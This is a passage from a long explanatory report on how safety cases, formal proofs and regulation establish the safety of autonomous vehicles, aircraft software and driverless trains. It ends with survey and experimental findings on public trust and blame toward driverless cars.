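or about once in 200,000 hours. That is 50 times the rate in the case, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Reducing that doubt would do far more for the estimate than proving an even lower injury rate.

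### AMLAS and UL 4600

The inspection robot's wrapper follows rules that engineers wrote. If the robot also used a neural network to recognise people, its safety case would need a part about the training data. The usual guide is AMLAS, from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It divides the work into six stages:

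1. Define what the component does and how it could contribute to an accident.
2. Turn this into requirements for the component, such as how many people within 5 m it may miss.
3. Show that the training and test data cover the conditions of use.
4. Justify how the developers trained and selected the network.
5. Verify that the network meets its requirements on data that the developers did not use for training.
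6. Show that it still works as part of the whole machine.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. A proof of local robustness would belong in stage 5, together with an argument that the image changes the proof covers resemble the disturbances a camera encounters in use.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians and sets out the 34 documents that the process requires. The system ran only in a simulator and under narrow conditions, so this shows that developers can complete the process, but not that the result makes real cars safer. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes supervised learning from a fixed dataset, so it does not cover networks that keep learning during operation. Chen and colleagues add that most of the work is manual.

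UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for the safety of complete autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case but does not set a required level of safety or prescribe a technology. It lists many topics that the case must address, including sensor faults, maintenance, unusual road users and misuse, and the developer must explain why any topic does not apply. The lists make it harder to leave out an awkward subject, but a developer can still address one badly, so an independent assessor must review the case. The assessor may work for the same company as the developer.

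Under the standard, developers should also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that test particular claims during operation. For the inspection robot, one indicator could be how often its radiation readings differ by more than 10% from those of fixed sensors in the hall. If this happens more often than the limit allows, Goal 2 is false and the developer has to revise the case.

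### Cases that change during operation

Most safety cases describe a system as it was at approval. Software updates and worn parts can make a case wrong within weeks, so researchers are trying to connect its argument to the proofs and to operating data.

Abeywickrama and colleagues built the tool PRISM2GSN for the first of these connections and demonstrated it on their model of the inspection robot. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the tool reruns the PRISM model checker and redraws part of the GSN argument, with one goal for each property and the new result as its solution. The tool removes copying errors and prevents an old result from staying in the case unnoticed.

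The tool does not supply the further claims about the formula, the model and the code. It would copy the faulty formula for radiation warnings unchanged into the new argument. Engineers still have to link results from the other model checker by hand.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far published only a design for connecting the case to the robot's operation. Monitors on the robot would check assumptions about its sensors and surroundings, and each goal could have a minimum confidence, such as 95%. If an assumption failed or the confidence fell below the minimum, the goal would reopen and engineers would have to find new evidence for it.

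*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a way to calculate how confidence changes during operation and demonstrates it in three scenarios. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. This lets an assessor distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against the claim. By a common rule, r observations for a claim and s against it give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). For example, eight good patrols and no bad ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while 998 good patrols and no bad ones give a belief of 0.998 and an uncertainty of 0.002.

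Under this rule, if a monitor reports one bad patrol after 998 good ones, belief falls only from 0.998 to 0.997. That is reasonable for the claim that the robot usually slows down in time. If the claim is that it always does, one violation refutes it, and the goal should reopen regardless of the calculated belief.

### What an assessor needs, and what companies keep secret

An assessor must be able to check any part of the developer's work, but does not normally repeat all of it. For the robot's proof, the assessor needs the model, the formulas and the exact version of the model checker to rerun the check and try it on a deliberately broken wrapper. For the tests, the assessor needs the original records, including those of failed and abandoned runs. The list of defeaters shows which doubts the developer considered and which it accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby add that assessors may commission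 independent analyses, which requires money and time.

Assessors need to see the system in use as well as read its documents. Haddon-Cave recalls evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An assessor of the inspection robot should watch a patrol and talk to the people who retrieve the robot when it halts. Those people might point out that Emergency Retrieval, the mode in which it halts, leaves the robot where the radiation is highest, so the safest behaviour for the robot may be dangerous for them.

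The assessor must also be free to reject the case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, but the fire risk was still missed. An adviser the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to delay a project.

Trade secrecy makes a case harder to test, because a developer may have commercial reasons to withhold what the assessor needs. Source code and training data are valuable to competitors, and a frank list of defeaters would help the lawyers of anyone the machine injures. Companies can show this material to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else then has to trust the assessor's verdict. UL 4600 does not require the company to publish its case. Even a business partner may not see the critical evidence in time. Charter Technologies said this happened with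 Cohn's findings on VIPER.

A company could publish much of its case without revealing its code or how its product works. The public part could include its exact claims, their context, the assumptions behind each proof, the doubts the company has accepted and the assessor's conclusions. A competitor would learn little from the statement that the inspection robot measures radiation only at its four stops, but an outsider could use it to find the gap in Goal 1.

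## What do regulators accept as evidence?

The outsider who checks a safety case is usually an official deciding whether to approve a machine. A proof helps only as far as the official's rules let it count as evidence. Aviation and urban rail authorities have accepted proofs in place of some tests for more than two decades.

### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how its makers produced and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accept it as one way to show that airborne software meets the law.

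The number of objectives that software must meet depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26. At level A, developers must trace every piece of code to a requirement and show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

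Suppose a program extends the spoilers on an aircraft's wings if the wheels are on the ground and the system is armed, or if the pilot pulls a lever. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground | Armed | Lever pulled | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

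Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the third. The outcome changes within each pair. These tests exercise the logic thoroughly but use very few of the possible numerical inputs. If the program calculates "on the ground" from sensor readings and gets it wrong at an unusual weight, all four tests can still pass.

A proof can cover every number. The standard's 1992 predecessor mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that a developer could try to justify. DO-333, a supplement published together with DO-178C, sets out what they can count for. A developer may use proofs instead of some reviews of the requirements and design, and instead of many of the tests that compare code with its detailed requirements. The conditions include these:

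- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The developer states and justifies every assumption.
- If the proof is about the source code, the developer also shows that the property survives translation into machine instructions.
- The developer finds another way to detect missing requirements and code that serves no requirement, since measuring test coverage would normally help to reveal them.

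Developers must still run the finished program on the actual computer.

Regulators had accepted such proofs from Airbus before the supplement existed. For some of the A380's software, Airbus engineers wrote the requirements of each function as logical formulas and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the code satisfied them. These proofs replaced tests of the individual functions.

If there had been an equivalent of DO-333 for chips, Charter Technologies could have listed which objectives the proofs about VIPER met, and a buyer could have seen which remained unmet. But DO-333 gives credit only for showing that the code matches its requirements. A separate assessment of the aircraft covers whether those requirements are safe. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the requirements allowed the software to rely on one sensor.

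### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers write a program and its proof together:

1. They describe the software abstractly, as a set of variables and operations that change them, and state an invariant. For a railway, this could be that no two trains have permission to enter the same stretch of track.
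2. They prove that every operation preserves the invariant.
3. They rewrite the description in more detail, usually several times, and prove that each version is consistent with the one before.
4. When only constructs from ordinary programming remain, a translator turns the description into code, in this case in the language Ada.

Matra completed a chain of proofs similar to the one RSRE had planned for VIPER. According to *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, the engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, and had 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved about 92% of these automatically. People guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per working day. Matra dropped the usual tests of individual program units. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that the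 later tests of the whole software found no errors in the proved part.

Several things stayed outside the proof:

- **The first formal description.** People had to check that it matched the written requirements.
- **The translator, the compiler and the processor.** Matra added a check code to each value in the computer. If a fault corrupts a calculation, the value and its code no longer agree and the system goes into a safe state.
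- **The prover.** Engineers had added rules to help it finish difficult proofs. A false rule could have let a false proof through, so they validated the rules separately.
- **Everything else on the railway,** including the brakes, the doors, and software that did not affect safety.

The operator, RATP, had good reason to accept this evidence. In the 1980s it had used proofs to check SACEM, a system that controls train speeds on one of the busiest lines in the Paris region. By the time of line 14, its own engineers could read formal models, and they examined Matra's software. RATP had an interest in opening the line, but it was checking a supplier's work, not its own. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, has since listed formal methods as "highly recommended" for the two most critical safety levels.

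Line 14 was also unusually well suited to proof. Its trains run on dedicated tracks, with doors along the platform edges. The software works with positions, speeds and signals, which engineers can describe exactly, and a train that stops is nearly always safe. Aircraft fly in much less controlled surroundings, but the proofs for their software compare code with requirements that engineers have already written precisely. A robotaxi has to share open streets and recognise pedestrians without such requirements.

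### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments agree on technical rules for vehicles through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. It adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries admit vehicles to their markets differently. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The global technical regulation belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

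Neither text changed the law immediately. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported entry into force in about a month, but the official treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) allows six months for objections. The UN Regulation then counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries have objected. The global technical regulation takes effect only in countries that write it into their own rules.

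Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, describes what a manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning an organised way of handling safety from development to operation, with regular internal and independent audits;
- a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain;
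- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with reasons to trust each kind of test;
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service, investigating safety problems and reporting them to the authorities.

The authority examines this material and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

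The performance requirements are broad. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the text does not define causing a collision or set a following distance. A manufacturer could use RSS to define both, prove that its supervisor keeps the required distance, and offer the proof as evidence that the system meets the requirement. But the authority would first have to accept RSS as a definition of causing a collision, and then accept the braking values in the formula, before the proof could count as evidence.

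Manufacturers must show that their simulations are realistic enough to rely on. A proof about a braking car needs similar evidence for its model, so measurements showing that the simulated car brakes like the real one could support both the simulation and the proof.

DO-333 specifies what an aircraft developer can replace with a proof, and the new vehicle rules would benefit from something similar. It would fit naturally in the UN's draft guidance document on evidence and interpretation, which may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The rules themselves are also still developing. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would suit incidents like the one on Route 101, where three Waymo cars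 made the same mistake.

### California: miles plus a safety case

Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, California requires both a fixed amount of testing and a safety case. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles per phase, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

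These distances are far too short to measure how often a car injures people. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. Test miles can reveal frequent problems, such as a car that often blocks junctions, but regulators need other evidence about rare injuries.

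The safety case is supposed to provide some of the evidence. It must cover the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. Applicants submit a "comprehensive description" of the case to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which may consult outside experts. A proof could be part of that submission.

Some of California's other rules are precise enough that a developer could try to prove its software follows them. When local emergency officials send a message closing an area, the manufacturer has two minutes from receiving it to order its cars to leave, and no other driverless car may enter. A developer could use model checking to show that its dispatch software always sends the order in time and never sends another car into the closed area. The proof would assume that the message arrives and that the cars have a working data connection. A fire or an earthquake could break that connection, so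 the developer would also have to show what a car does when it is cut off.

The department keeps collecting evidence after it grants a permit. Manufacturers must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. If problems appear, the department can restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating area, or the weather in which it operates. In November 2026, for example, it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep running on city streets.

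### The US federal government and China

American federal vehicle standards work differently from a safety case. The law requires them to be specific and objective, so that anyone can test whether a vehicle complies. One requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 m on a test track. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls once the vehicles are on the road.

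These standards cover the vehicle's equipment but include almost nothing about how a driverless system should drive. Many were also written on the assumption that somebody is sitting behind a steering wheel. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* explains that the agency has therefore studied how 81 of them apply to unconventional designs. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to revise several, including those for gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights. The revisions will make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but they won't create a test of how the car drives.

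NHTSA has also taken part in the UN's work. In January 2026, it asked in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards, and how it would affect innovation. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July, may include chapters on safety cases and verification, and is accepting comments until July 2027. So for now, no federal official has to approve a driverless system's safety case before it goes on the road. A manufacturer can use proofs in a voluntary safety case, or to answer NHTSA if it later investigates a defect.

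Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that requiring safety cases without independent assessment would let manufacturers approve their own systems. It also asked how to measure whether a system is as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is the UN's general standard. Both objections also apply to formal proofs, because a manufacturer that writes its own specification and checks its own assumptions can produce a valid proof that is irrelevant to whether the system is safe.

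China helped draft the UN rules, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft global text with additional and more detailed provisions. Chinese manufacturers need government approval for a model before they can sell it, so the authorities can demand evidence in advance, which NHTSA generally cannot. More detailed provisions would also help with proofs, because a manufacturer does not have to persuade an official that its specification is the right one if the rule already defines the situation, the speeds and the required response. But a car may satisfy every requirement and still fail in a situation the rule leaves out.

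### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road and ready to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must judge this using a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers.

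The government published a draft statement in June 2026. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
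7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and police collision records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These reasons are sound, and the first agrees with calculations of how far a car must drive before its record is good evidence about deaths.

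The draft therefore describes behaviour that officials can test before authorisation. The government believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. In Assurance 2.0, this belief would be a side-claim that needs its own evidence. A car could drive well in every test and still make a rare mistake that no careful person would make, such as following a line of cones into a closed lane.

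Officials also have to decide how good a careful and competent driver is. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering setting the standard at a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. These are sensible ways to judge driving that people can watch, but an examiner is unlikely to see a failure that happens once in ten million miles.

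Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules, in similar places and circumstances. No mileage records exist for such drivers, so a developer would have to build this benchmark from simulations or specially collected data, and defend it.

A proof could help most with the ninth principle. The Act requires each authorisation to specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself. If a proof assumes a dry road and a speed below 50 km/h, the authorisation could set the same limits. The developer could then prove that the vehicle never engages its self-driving feature when its sensors report conditions outside those limits. The developer would need tests to show that the sensors can detect a wet road. The seventh principle includes "being considerate around pedestrians", which would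 be much harder to express as a formula.

The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle the technical approval and the separate authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A regulator will then monitor authorised vehicles. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the proof that first persuaded officials. The system is not yet operating, and no one can authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved the Statement of Safety Principles. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government promises further consultation so that the detailed regulations can follow by the second half of 2027.

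### The EU AI Act and machine learning in aircraft

The EU's AI Act has duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but it largely leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own safety laws. When the EU updates the technical rules under those laws, it must take the Act's main requirements into account. A learned component that helps to run a city's traffic lights comes under the Act directly, as a safety component in the management of road traffic. Its provider must:

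- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data;
- keep technical documentation and make the system record events automatically;
- give the organisation that uses the system clear instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In most cases of this kind, the provider checks its own compliance, declares that the system conforms and registers it. Outside bodies assess certain biometric systems and many AI components in products that already need an independent check. The Act does not assign proofs a fixed weight, but a provider could prove that a guard around the learned component never lets conflicting traffic lights turn green together, and use that proof as evidence about the guard.

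These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare evidence and officials more time to decide what they will accept.

EASA has gone into much more technical detail. DO-178C does not fit neural networks, because nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement. Its coverage tests are also nearly meaningless for them. A network's code mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a few inputs can run all of it even if the network has learned its task badly.

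EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) calls for "learning assurance". Developers must show that their data cover the conditions of use, that the network performs well on new data, and that it remains stable when inputs change slightly. They must then show that the version on the aircraft's computer preserves the properties of the trained network. The rounding errors that defeated neural-network verifiers would matter at this step. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

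The agency has also tried out proofs. In *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The properties suited to formal analysis included that small changes in the input do not change the estimate much, and that the estimate falls when signs of wear increase. Engineers can specify these properties because they understand how bearings wear out. As with ACAS Xu, a favourable result is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a network that processes camera images.

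### Rules about tests, processes and goals

The value of a proof to a regulator depends on what the rule fixes:

| The rule fixes | Example | The official checks | What a proof can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test | Stop from 100 km/h within 70 m | The measured distance | Nothing, unless the rule accepts it in place of the test |
| A process | DO-178C | Whether the developer met each objective | Meet named objectives on stated conditions |
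| A goal | As safe as a careful and competent driver | Whether the whole argument is convincing | Support any claim that the developer can connect to the goal |

Rules that specify fixed tests are easy to enforce and hold small and large companies to the same standard. They work well for brakes, because an inspector can predict fairly well from a few stops on a track how a car will stop on similar surfaces, but they work badly for driving, because a developer can tune a car to pass known scenarios. A fixed test can still supply a number for a proof. Stopping from 100 km/h within 70 m implies an average deceleration of at least 5.5 m/s² on the test surface. That figure could support the braking value in a following-distance rule, as long as the proof covers only roads with similar grip and cars whose brakes are still in good condition.

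A process rule lets officials inspect completed work without waiting for accidents. Under DO-333, a proof can therefore count toward specific certification objectives. But a careful process can still deliver the wrong product if the requirements are wrong.

Goals allow new methods and do not become outdated when technology changes, but they leave the most open to dispute. A manufacturer may present a proof as strong evidence of "careful and competent" driving, and an official who disagrees has no agreed conditions to judge it by. The UN rules, California and Britain all use a mixture of approaches. This makes sense because officials can use the goal to find gaps in the process and a fixed test to find false claims in the manufacturer's argument. Proofs would be most useful if officials also published conditions for accepting them, like those in DO-333.

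### Can the authorities judge what they receive?

An official who receives a formal proof needs to understand its specification, model and assumptions. RATP could do this for line 14 because it had spent years building the expertise and was buying a single system. Vehicle authorities will receive safety cases from many companies, each with different software that changes every few weeks.

The UN Regulation's competence requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval. Britain's representative said so when Switzerland asked whether they also apply to authorities in countries that receive approved vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that use the UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one country can put a badly examined system on the roads of many others. Sharing assessments does spare scarce experts from rechecking the same model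 in every country, but a receiving authority would be safer if it could at least read the assumptions and compare them with its own roads and weather.

California's department can quickly obtain skills it lacks by consulting outside experts. But few people understand both formal verification and driverless cars, and many of them have worked for the companies concerned. The department also needs someone on its own staff who knows what to ask the experts. Even skilled staff need complete information, which the FAA did not get about MCAS.

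Legal powers can improve regulators' access to evidence. The British Act will let the transport secretary demand documents from the company responsible for a vehicle, and require it to put information into a new form. A company that misleads the regulator about safety could face prosecution. An official could then require the complete formal model instead of a summary, and ask the company to redo the proof assuming a longer reaction time. An authority that sees only a description of a safety case, even a comprehensive one, cannot run this check.

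If a manufacturer submits a machine-checked proof, the authority can recheck it automatically and use AI agents to look for behaviour that the specification should forbid but doesn't. The authority will still need people on the road and in the control room to find out whether the proof's assumptions are true.

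## What evidence does the public believe?

An official who doubts a proof can rerun it or consult an expert. Most people who share the road with a driverless car will never see the proof, so they have to judge the car by other evidence, such as a certificate, crash statistics, a ride in one or a news report about an accident.

### Workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in which researchers asked 84 members of the British public what would convince them. Leicester, Stirling, and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk each had two workshops for residents, one for drivers and one for people who don't drive.

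The participants discussed road safety, watched a video, questioned an expert, and sorted cards describing traffic situations and types of evidence. A survey afterwards asked each person to choose the one type of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe.

| Most trusted information | People |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collisions and injuries | 16 |
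| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from public trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

The discussions fit these answers. Participants did not want companies to "mark their own homework", and some said they would distrust anything that came directly from a manufacturer. They were willing to trust government bodies, including the Department for Transport. The department had commissioned the workshops, so some participants may have overstated their trust in it out of politeness.

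Only six people put explanations first, but others wanted them too. Non-drivers from Norfolk, for example, considered it essential that someone explain in plain language what a car would do in an unusual situation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government's earlier view was that explainability did not need its own safety principle. The survey is weak support for that view because it asked only for people's first choice.

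The workshops also changed what people thought of the legal standard for self-driving vehicles. The share who considered a "careful and competent" driver a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% to 72.6%, and the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. Much of this change probably came from the organisers explaining what the phrase meant. One participant thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others would have limited it to the top 5%. The organisers showed a graph that placed the standard well above the average driver, and support grew once people understood this. Someone who reads only the words "careful and competent" may have a much lower standard in mind.

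The sample was not representative, so these figures can't show what most British people think. There was no comparison group that answered both surveys without attending a workshop. Formal proof was not among the options. The 35 people who chose certification may want the certifier to check proofs, or may never have heard of formal proof.

### How much safer than a person?

Representative surveys show that most people are still wary. In May 2026, 65% of American adults thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the opposite, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, people in Britain were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.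 Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that 20% of them would be comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 43% of people in Singapore. Jobs are another reason for wariness besides safety, since more than 60% of the British respondents expected driverless vehicles to harm employment.

*Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* (Suraci) describes a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK how safe a driverless car would have to be for them to use it. If the car was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver, 3.7% would use it. The figure rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and three quarters if it was much safer. In a second survey, support for introducing such cars widely almost doubled if they would mean 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries. In the US, 64%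 of people who had never taken a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

These questions were hypothetical, so respondents could take the safety figures as true. In reality, people first have to hear about a figure and believe it. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, a far larger improvement than the 10% that almost doubled support in Britain. Yet only 7% of Americans consider a driverless car the safer ride. Some of this doubt may be reasonable, because YouGov asked about driverless cars in general and most companies publish much less than Waymo. But if many people have not heard of the evidence or don't believe it, making the cars safer will do little to change their minds.

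People also underestimate how much harm human drivers do. On average, Suraci's respondents guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711. So a claim that driverless cars would halve that number will sound less impressive than it should.

### Blame when a driverless car crosses the line

When Weast presented RSS, he asked whether people would forgive a driverless car for crossing a line to get around an obstacle. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied this question in three online experiments, published in January 2026 as *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*

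Each participant read nine short illustrated stories about a vehicle in difficulty. In one, a pedestrian suddenly walks into the road. Some participants read that an automated system was driving, and others that a professional driver was. The instructions gave both "an impeccable safety record". The experiments differed in what the vehicle did:

- In the first, it crossed a broken white line, which is legal in Britain if it is safe.
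- In the second, it crossed double solid lines, which is illegal.
- In the third, it refused to cross the solid lines and braked or waited instead.

In the first two experiments, some participants read stories that ended in a collision with minor injuries, and others read stories that ended in a near miss. In the third, some of the bad endings were only traffic jams. After each story, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they blamed the driver or system and how much they would trust it in future.

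The table shows average trust and the size of the main effects, measured by η². η² runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains.

| | Legal crossing | Illegal crossing | Refusal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 152 | 171 |
| Trust in the human driver | 7.29 | 6.17 | 7.40 |
| Trust in the automated system | 5.17 | 3.94 | 5.60 |
| Effect of human or machine on trust (η²) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
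| Effect of human or machine on blame (η²) | Not significant overall | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effect of a good or bad outcome on blame (η²) | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Participants blamed the machine slightly more than the human driver, whether it broke the rule or kept it. When the crossing was legal, they blamed the machine more only in emergencies. The outcome affected blame much more than who was driving. For an illegal crossing, average blame was 5.49 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss, although the vehicle made the same choice in both cases and events outside its control determined the outcome.

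This is bad news for a manufacturer that hopes to defend itself by proving that its car always obeys the rules. The cars in the third experiment stayed behind the solid line, and participants still blamed them more when this ended badly. A proof that a car made the proper response under RSS may also fail to persuade people who have seen it crash. The experiments did not test this directly, because nobody showed participants a proof or explained why the car acted as it did.

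The trust ratings also suggest that a good record described in a sentence does not persuade people. Participants trusted the machine about two points less than the human, even though both had the same "impeccable" record. Their trust in the machine correlated strongly with their earlier views of driverless cars (0.61 in the first experiment), but how much they blamed it did not correlate significantly with those views.

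### Trust after a crash

Even fictional incidents affected people's attitudes to driverless cars in general. People who read about near misses after legal crossings came to trust the technology more. Those who read about collisions after illegal crossings became less willing to use it.

Real crashes have had a similar effect. The American motoring organisation AAA regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear was declining in January 2018, when about 20 million more drivers would have trusted such a vehicle than a year earlier. Several widely publicised crashes followed, two of them fatal. The share of drivers too afraid to ride then rose from 63% to 73%, according to *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins).

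In January 2025, 61% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). That was roughly the level before the crashes of 2018. But only 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), so many people who are no longer afraid are still undecided.

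Losing trust after a single death can be reasonable. In 2018 the test fleets had driven far fewer miles than American drivers cover per death, so a death was a reason to doubt that the cars were as safe as human drivers. But Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe was mainly evidence about how Uber ran its tests. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so its figures can't show whether people became warier of Uber than of its competitors.

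Zhang and colleagues suspect that people judge driverless cars as a group but treat a bad human driver as an exception. Judging the cars as a group makes sense within one fleet, because they run the same software, but less sense across companies.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose one company's cars are safe and another's are dangerous, and 40% of people trust each company. If an advertising campaign for driverless cars raises both figures to 60%, more people will ride in the dangerous cars. If an independent audit instead raises trust in the safe company to 50% and lowers trust in the other to 10%, overall trust falls, but it better matches which cars are safe.

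Research on public attitudes often aims to increase trust. Suraci recommends telling the public how many people are hurt on the roads today, partly to build support for automated vehicles. This would correct a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a safe company from a dangerous one. Macintosh, a researcher at the University of York, sets a better goal of "justified confidence". She argues that developers need ways to demonstrate that their systems are safe, so that the public can believe their assurances.

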